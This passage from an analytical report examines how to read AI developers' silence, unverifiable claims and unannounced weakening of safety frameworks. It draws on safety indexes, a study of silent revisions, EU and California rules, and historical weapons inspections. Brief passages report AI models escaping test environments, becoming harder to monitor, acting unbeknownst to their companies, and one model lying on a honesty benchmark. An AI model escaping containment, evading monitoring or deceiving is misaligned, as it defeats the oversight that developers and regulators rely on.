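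Some companies stay silent for reasons unrelated to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that voluntary self-governance and information sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. Later editions give reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this. However, the link between silence and low scores in July 2026 is stronger when the Chinese companies are excluded. The lowest-scoring respondent is then Meta, at 1.32, and the highest-scoring silent company is xAI, at 0.65.

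A company might also object to the institute itself. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company trying to build superintelligence may see little reason to help with the rest of the report.

Of the four silences in July 2026, xAI's is the most informative because the company had answered before, so it knew about the survey and had no general policy of ignoring it. It may have had more to hide after the scandal over Grok's images that January, or it may have had nobody available to fill in the form. A lack of staff would normally be an innocent explanation, but here it would itself be a safety concern, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

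### How reviewers handle missing answers

The index has no fixed rule for missing evidence. Reviewers receive a sheet of evidence on each company, with its survey answers highlighted, and give a letter grade for each section they assess. The institute averages these grades. In July 2026 the reviewers disagreed about companies that had disclosed almost nothing on governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F for that section, so in practice the lack of evidence counted heavily against them.

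The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it leaves the security of model weights out of its index, because companies rarely disclose enough to assess it. This avoids penalising a company for keeping its defences secret, but a company could also get a good grade while its weights are badly protected.

### Answers that nobody can check

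Getting an answer doesn't always help. In its response for the December 2025 edition, xAI said that it had commissioned outside testing of Grok 4 but did not name the testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also said that at least one tester had more than five weeks with a version of the model without safety training, and that all the tests finished before its staff began using the model widely.

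On paper, this was better than what OpenAI reported for GPT-5. OpenAI's testers had three weeks at most, and they finished after the model was in broad use inside the company. But OpenAI named nine organisations, including METR, which published its own full report. A journalist could ask any of the nine whether the tests took place, which nobody could do for xAI. Google DeepMind didn't name its outside testers individually either. Z.ai named one, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry.

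To illustrate how informative a name is, suppose that before seeing a company's answer, an observer is 70% confident that the company commissioned outside tests.

| Answer | If it commissioned tests | If it did not | Observer's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says so and names the testers | 60% | 1% | 99% |
| Says so without naming them | 30% | 20% | 78% |
| Doesn't claim any tests | 10% | 79% | 23% |

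A company's claim that its models were tested is some evidence of testing even if it doesn't name the testers, because many companies that had run no tests wouldn't say they had. Contracts may also prevent a company from naming its testers. But even if xAI's statement was true, outsiders couldn't tell what the testers looked for or what they found.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Its reviewers were probably more sceptical of xAI. They gave the company a D for risk assessment in December 2025, and the report recommended more meaningful external oversight.

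Wang and colleagues were strict about vague claims. Salesforce said it rewards people who report flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Even so, a 1 on their scorecard usually rests on a company's own description of what it does. They gave Anthropic the point for detecting insider threats because its policy indicates that it has a programme for this, but they could not check whether the programme works. Because the scores depend on what companies disclose, they can be too high as well as too low.

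### Companies that sat out the Transparency Index

Counting silence as failure is easier to justify when a scorecard measures transparency. A developer that tells nobody about its training data is not transparent about it, however carefully it chose the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 transparency indicators.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that its researchers contacted 23 developers and that seven agreed to submit a report on their main model, down from 14 in 2024. The researchers prepared reports themselves for six others, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, and scored them anyway. The other ten developers got no score. Some may have been ineligible because they had released no model that year, but a less prominent company may be able to stay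 out of the ranking by not replying.

A prominent company that doesn't take part loses a chance to add information. In the 2024 edition, companies' reports contained new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Taking part doesn't guarantee a good score. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Mistral, which stayed out in 2025, fell from 55 points to 18, while Meta, which took part, fell from 60 to 31. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may account for part of both falls.

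### Three ways to score a missing answer

Suppose a scorecard has 30 indicators. The evidence shows that a company met 12 of them and failed 6, and nobody outside the company knows whether it met the other 12. A researcher could count the unknowns as failures, which gives 12 out of 30, or 40%. Leaving them out gives 12 out of 18, or 67%. The researcher could also report a range of 40% to 80%, since the company might have met anywhere from 12 to 24 of the indicators.

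Both figures depend on an assumption about the unknowns. The 40% is correct only if the company met none of them, and the 67% only if it met eight. The unravelling argument supports the lower figure, but only where disclosure has few drawbacks for the company. The higher figure is probably too high in most cases, because companies publish their successes more readily than their failures.

The choice of rule also affects what the company has reason to publish next.

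| Rule for unknowns | Score now | After proving one more success | After admitting one more failure | If it had hidden one known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| Leave out | 67% | 68% | 63% | 71% |
| Report a range | 40–80% | 43–80% | 40–77% | 40–83% |

Counting unknowns as failures gives a company a reason to document everything it does well, perhaps including security details it would be wiser to keep private. But the company has no reason to admit a failure, since silence gets the same score and attracts less attention.

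Leaving unknowns out of the score is the worst rule for a voluntary questionnaire because it rewards concealment. If the company had hidden all six failures, it would score 100%. So would a company that gave a favorable answer to one question and ignored the other 29.

When a score is given as a range, a company can raise the lower end only by proving successes. Hiding a failure raises only the upper end, which doesn't help the company if readers judge it by the lower end. If they judge it by the midpoint, hiding one failure still gains it almost two points. None of the three rules rewards a company for admitting a failure. A scorer who wants to encourage candour has to give separate credit for answering, as the Future of Life Institute does, but then the grade no longer measures only safety.

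The rule can change which company comes out ahead. Suppose a rival met 15 indicators and failed 9, with 6 unknown. The rival leads by 50% to 40% if unknowns count as failures, but trails by 63% to 67% if they are left out. Its range of 50% to 70% lies inside the first company's, so the evidence doesn't show which is better. News reports tend to focus on rank, though, as when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh.

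Adobe's results show what a range would look like. Wang and colleagues gave the company 11 points out of 30, or 37%. For nine of its 19 zeros, they found something relevant but judged it insufficient, and for the other ten they found nothing. Three of those ten belong to the pledge on public reporting, where finding nothing does suggest a failure. If those three and the nine insufficient cases count as failures, seven zeros remain unknown, and Adobe's score lies between 37% and 60%. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so anyone could work out a similar range for the other 15 companies.

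## Selective compliance: unannounced changes, partial signatures and required answers

Scorecards grade the promises a company has in force on a given day. Between gradings, the company can rewrite a promise. It can also choose which parts of an outside code to sign and which of a regulator's questions to answer. AI developers omit most changes to their safety frameworks from their own summaries or describe them only vaguely, but this doesn't reliably show whether a change was for the worse. Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice is also weak evidence that a company is breaking EU law. Silence is much more informative when a regulator can fine a company for it, but the threat of a fine also makes an ordinary answer less reassuring.

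### How many changes developers announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published at least two versions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment was any statement that bound the company to a practice, however loosely. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, consequences or strength, or if it changed who had to act or what the company would disclose.

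He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn about each change. A change was announced if the account identified it and its direction, at least for a class of commitments. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its class but not how it had changed. If the account did neither, the change was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

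strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%.

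The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision, so the rates exclude them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a model with "high" risk | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Announced in the changelog |
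| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold for speeding up AI research, with "2x" as an example | The same threshold without a number | Definitions had been "sharpened" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Not in any of the 12 changelog items |
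| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy only if a model lies less than half the time on a set benchmark | A general standard of acceptable risk | None published |

Long accounts weren't much more informative than short ones. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision was about 14,000 words long but omitted 27 of 86 material changes, while a DeepMind changelog of about 360 words omitted only 3 of 27. The strict rate tended to be lower when a developer listed more separate items, though eight pairs are too few to measure this relationship well.

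The most complete account of a revision is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's prose summaries fully identified only three. For two of the changes, though, a reader couldn't tell from the redline whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

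By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file containing its framework with a different text that had the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced existing ones, but the replacement dropped models that only matched them. Researchers testing a company against its promises should therefore save a dated copy of the framework before they start.

### Whether developers hide their weakenings

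Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only about 48% of all changes. Zhu also counted changes that partly strengthened and partly weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without those changes, the 75% falls to 70%.

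On the strict measure, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's counts show where this gap comes from.

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing commitment weakened, removed or moved (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Existing commitment strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| New commitment (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

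Developers omitted weakenings altogether almost exactly as often as strengthenings. They differed in how clearly they described the changes they did mention.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger partly to "structural secrecy", in which specialisation keeps anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole picture. The staff who write a changelog may similarly record the changes they intended and miss those they didn't. They would then omit many changes, but weakenings no more often than strengthenings. Other researchers have described organisations that show outsiders one set of rules and work by another. In that case, bad news would be harder to find than good news. Zhu thinks the difference between 70% and 52% fits the second explanation better, but he draws no conclusion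 about intent.

The evidence for deliberate concealment is weak. Developers did not clearly announce 62% of their new commitments, which a company trying to look good would have advertised. Silence also barely helps predict the direction of a change. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments that came with an account and 79% of those made silently. Developers also announced several of their most conspicuous weakenings, such as Meta's, although they may have expected outsiders to notice those anyway.

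Vague descriptions are more suspicious than silent changes. A company that has made a threshold stricter has good reason to say so, and Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume that a "sharpened" definition was probably not stricter. Developers could have left most of the silent changes unannounced by mistake. A preference for flattering language could explain why they describe weakenings less clearly, even if nobody planned it, since an author may naturally write "expanded" about one section and "updated" about another. Early drafts of the changelogs would help show whether the vagueness was deliberate, because replacing a specific sentence with a vague one would be good evidence of concealment.

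The figures are also less reliable than they look. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, which is a minor concern because Anthropic makes Claude and the study includes Anthropic's policies. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, and the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two further models' codes matched his well on which changes were material, but much less well on which ones developers had announced.

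The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of the eight revisions. If the gap were equally likely to go either way in each revision, seven or more of the eight would go this way about 3.5% of the time. But OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings, and the gap in Anthropic's largest revision was only two percentage points.

### Two changes to Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in at least two steps, and announced only the later one clearly. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Under an October 2024 revision, if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary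 measures. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that identified this change.

Anthropic retained a narrower promise to pause training a sufficiently capable model until adequate security was in place, but removed it in February 2026. Under the new text, the company will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors, but only as long as it believes it has one. This time, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up commitments that bound it alone.

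Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pause pledge makes a company's own test results less trustworthy, because the people interpreting them know that finding such capabilities would stop the work.

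The announcement is evidence of candour, because a company that treated its pledges as publicity could have left this one in place and ignored it. Suppose 60% of developers that take their written pledges seriously would withdraw one they no longer expected to keep, compared with 20% of other developers. An observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic took its pledges seriously would be 75% confident after the withdrawal. But the same observer should now think Anthropic much less likely to pause while its rivals continued, since the company has explained why it won't promise to.

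Even this candid announcement did not mention that Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate document.

### Signing part of the EU's code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that these companies can follow to show they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

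The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The list has changed since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories.

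Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote publicly in July 2025 that Meta would not sign because the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Whether or not he was right, a company could object to the code on these grounds and still obey the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way.

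A signature is modest evidence too, because signing benefits developers whether or not they intend to comply. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Suppose that 80% of developers that intend to comply would sign, and 60% of the others would too. An observer who was 70% confident that a developer intended to comply would be 76% confident after it signed and 54% confident after it refused.

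Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't seem to reflect a general reluctance to explain itself. In the changelog for its 2026 framework, Meta clearly identified 27 of 81 material changes, while Microsoft, which signed the code, clearly identified 3 of 21 in its own changelog. Someone who judged the companies by their signatures alone would probably have expected Microsoft to identify the larger share. These figures measure how well each company described its revisions, not how safe its models are.

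xAI's choice is harder to interpret. By leaving out transparency and copyright, it avoided the code's specific methods for documenting models and respecting copyright. It may have had something to hide about its training data, or it may have wanted freedom to argue about copyright in court. The partial signature doesn't distinguish between these motives.

Zhu notes that the chapter xAI did sign requires signatories to accompany each update of their framework with a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and to give the update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. xAI published no account of its December 2025 and June 2026 revisions, but it may have sent one to the AI Office privately. Outsiders therefore can't fully check whether xAI kept this commitment, though the AI Office can.

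### The EU's first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from providers under Article 91 of the Act, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation took effect on 10 August that sets out how these evaluations work, including how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, failing to comply with a request, giving false or incomplete information, or refusing access to a model.

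Models that were on the market before August 2025 come under full EU enforcement only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Until then, a company risks less by saying nothing about an older model than about a new one.

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, though accounts differ on the exact day. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Their silence while answers were voluntary was apparently one reason they received a formal request.

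A company that received no request wasn't necessarily better or worse than those that did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission didn't send security requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission named no recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

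There is some doubt about whether these companies had to answer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only for a false or misleading reply. But Mondaq also describes requests for information as legally binding, and Rhein-Zeitung called these requests binding. Fining companies only for false answers would make answers more truthful but give a company with bad news a reason not to reply.

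The companies did reply, Virkkunen said in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing the answers when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, this time about their models' escapes from test environments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

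The companies might have had legal grounds to resist, because experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A refusal on those grounds would have been much weaker evidence of a cover-up than an unexplained refusal.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Three campaign groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, were urging EU leaders to follow up by evaluating models and, if necessary, fining companies or removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about themselves. Building that capacity may take time. The Commission's AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

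### How a fine changes the meaning of silence

A fine for silence is more likely to make a compliant company answer than a non-compliant one. A compliant company may ignore a voluntary questionnaire to save staff time or protect a secret, but few would risk 3% of their revenue for those reasons. A company whose honest answer would prove a serious breach has more reason to stay silent. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is the same for silence as for the breach, so answering might not reduce what the company has to pay.

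Suppose 70 of 100 developers keep a commitment. Without a fine, 40% of the compliant developers and 80% of the other 30 ignore a request. With a fine, these shares fall to 2% and 20%.

| | Compliant developers who stay silent | Non-compliant developers who stay silent | Chance that a silent developer complies | Chance that a developer who answers complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 28 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 54% | 88% |
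| Fine | 1.4 of 70, on average | 6 of 30 | 19% | 74% |

With the fine for not answering, nearly all compliant developers answer, so silence becomes much stronger evidence of non-compliance. An answer is also less reassuring, because most non-compliant developers now answer too. A regulator that can compel answers therefore learns less from who replies and has to examine the content of the replies.

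The fine has the same effect in the earlier model of costly disclosure, where developers have scores from 0 to 100. Let c be the cost of answering and f the fine for silence. A developer at the threshold T is indifferent when

T − c = T/2 − f, which gives T = 2(c − f)

With a cost of 30, a fine of 20 for silence lowers the threshold for answering from 60 to 20 and the average score of silent developers from 30 to 10, just as cutting the cost to 10 would. If the fine is at least as large as the cost, everyone answers. Confidentiality can have some of the same effect, since a company loses less by telling a regulator a secret than by publishing it.

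A fine can't make a company report an incident it doesn't know about. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A company that doesn't report an incident may therefore have missed it rather than hidden it. Higher fines might encourage companies to monitor their agents better, but could also tempt them to monitor less closely.

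These calculations apply to an observer who can see who answered. Outsiders learned only from Virkkunen that the companies had replied to the first requests, and they don't know what the replies contained. Compulsory answers help the public only to the extent that the regulator acts on them or publishes something about them.

### California's duty to follow a framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The strict silent revision rate was 60% across the three revisions before the law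 took effect and 67% across the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

A legal duty to follow a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, says this framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. On her account, Anthropic could therefore drop its pause pledge two months later without changing the promises California could enforce.

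Zhu gives Anthropic some credit because its compliance framework commits it to a changelog, which goes beyond what the law requires. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can see what the company says it changed but can't compare the texts.

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts against its developers' wishes. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, however, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

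OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two critics whom Gallagher cites, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the promise was much weaker than it looked, because the company might never be able to say confidently that a model had triggered it. If the critics are correct, OpenAI broke its framework. Either way, anyone relying on the framework would have expected safeguards that OpenAI did not think it had promised. OpenAI deserves some credit for the acknowledgement on page 29, which helped outsiders find the problem.

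A company's later conduct can help an observer judge such an explanation. A developer that found a real ambiguity could fix it with a one-line amendment. Zhu's collection, completed in September 2026, contains no substantive revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework after April 2025, so the disputed wording was apparently still in force seven months after the release. By then OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, which may explain the delay.

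Google had a similar dispute the same month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A vague or negative first answer may therefore mean only that the company hasn't looked into the question properly.

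xAI's framework of August 2025 left less room for argument. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see the conflict immediately because the promise contained a number. xAI removed that number in June 2026, and it published no explanation.

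Courts or regulators could eventually settle disputes like these, but California's penalties give companies little reason to avoid them. Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. A small fine also does little to discourage companies from staying silent or interpreting the rules in their own favor. But an admission could be used in a lawsuit, so even a company that privately accepted a complaint would have reason to call its wording ambiguous.

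## Tests and refusals between states

The EU can fine a company that ignores its questions, but no state has that power over another, so when a state refuses an inspection, the others have to decide for themselves what the refusal means. North Korea refused inspectors in 1993, after laboratory samples had already contradicted its account, and it later built nuclear weapons. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, and the US government concluded that it was hiding weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The two cases differed in the other evidence available. American officials can test many Chinese AI models without asking because the developers publish the weights, but this reveals little about how the companies train or guard their models. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of AI incidents, but they have published no rules to help either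 side interpret a missing warning.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

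Inspectors then took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the separation. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is

1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

which is 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. A single experiment should have left plutonium of a single age. The samples instead pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it. The IAEA's public account of the case says that the mismatch suggested undeclared plutonium.

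American satellite photographs showed two sites near Yongbyon that looked like nuclear waste stores and that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. Samples of the waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, requested a special inspection, a visit to places outside the routine programme. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work, and it accused the agency of acting on American intelligence. The IAEA's board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

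On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and said that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The board did not say that North Korea had a bomb, but by the end of the year American intelligence analysts reportedly thought it more likely than not that the country had one or two.

North Korea had other reasons to refuse. Admitting inspectors to a military site because of American photographs would have invited more such requests. The US and South Korea were also about to hold a large military exercise, which North Korea cited when it announced its withdrawal. North Korea could also use doubt about its plutonium in negotiations. Under a deal with the US in October 1994, it froze its reactor programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors, and it could put off full inspection for years.

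The samples mattered much more than the refusal. Suppose an observer initially gave a 50% chance that North Korea was hiding plutonium. If contradictory samples were 90% likely with hidden plutonium and 5% likely without it, perhaps through contamination or laboratory error, the samples alone would raise the probability to 95%. If a state would refuse the inspection 80% of the time with hidden plutonium and 40% of the time without it, the refusal would then raise the probability only to 97%. Without the samples, the refusal would have raised it from 50% to 67%.

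North Korea's 2006 nuclear test confirmed that it wanted weapons, but didn't reveal how much plutonium it had hidden by 1992, because the country had separated much more in 2003. Inspectors never established the original amount, so its refusal did conceal something valuable, even though it convinced few people that there was nothing to find.

### Iraq's missing stockpiles

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq declared some of them and hid the rest. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors pursued trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons, keeping few records, and continued to deny that it had ever made biological weapons.

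The UN's inspectors disproved that denial with evidence from Iraq's suppliers. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria, and could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August, it also admitted putting them into weapons.

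Iraq's early obstruction had concealed real programmes, and most governments assumed that its later obstruction did too. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned only in November 2002. Iraq then submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that answered few of the open questions. In February 2003 Blix, who by then led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

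The American government did reach that conclusion, and the independent evidence for it was poor. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Meanwhile the UN team carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. The IAEA reported in March that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

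After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned officials. Its final report, the Duelfer report (2004), concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently not resumed making them. It did not rule out that a few weapons remained, and searchers found some old chemical shells. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his programmes once the UN lifted its sanctions, so suspicions about his intentions were better founded than those about his stocks.

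Explanations of why a largely disarmed country behaved as if it were armed differ:

- **Iran.** The Duelfer report argues that Saddam wanted to satisfy the UN without letting Iran see how weak he was. Some of his own generals were surprised to learn, shortly before the war, that he had no such weapons.
- **His own safety.** Gregory Koblentz, in *Saddam Versus the Inspectors* (2018), stresses that the services that dealt with the inspectors also protected Saddam from coups. His fear of spying was justified, since the US had used the first UN inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.
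- **Old lies.** Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), uses captured Iraqi records to argue that leaders feared punishment for each past deception they admitted. They also had trouble making their own officials cooperate. She doubts that Iraq was deliberately bluffing.

Iraq also had little to gain from candour. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that giving up the weapons would not be enough to end the sanctions. Because Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping proper records, it couldn't easily have proved that they were gone. It resembled the developers in Dye's model who stay silent because they have no evidence to show.

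An observer who misjudges how often a disarmed state would obstruct inspectors can reach a badly wrong conclusion about whether it has weapons. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had stockpiles, and that an Iraq with stockpiles would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them only 10% of the time, obstruction raises the probability of stockpiles to 90%. If the motives above would lead a disarmed Iraq to obstruct them 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. If the inspections of 2002–03 had a 40% chance of missing any stockpiles that existed, their failure to find any should have lowered the estimate from 90% to 78% in the first case and from 60% to 38% in the second.

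Some American analysts hardly changed their views when searches found nothing. A presidential commission that reviewed the intelligence in 2005 found that analysts had tended to attribute missing evidence to successful Iraqi deception. For someone who reasons that way, a search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no inspection could clear the country.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

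States can also test a method of inspection before anyone depends on it. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but by the mid-1980s neither had ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. Much of the dispute was about seismology. The hard rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits seismic waves better than the rock beneath the US site in Nevada, so an explosion there looks larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada.

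The size of an explosion is related to its seismic magnitude by a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

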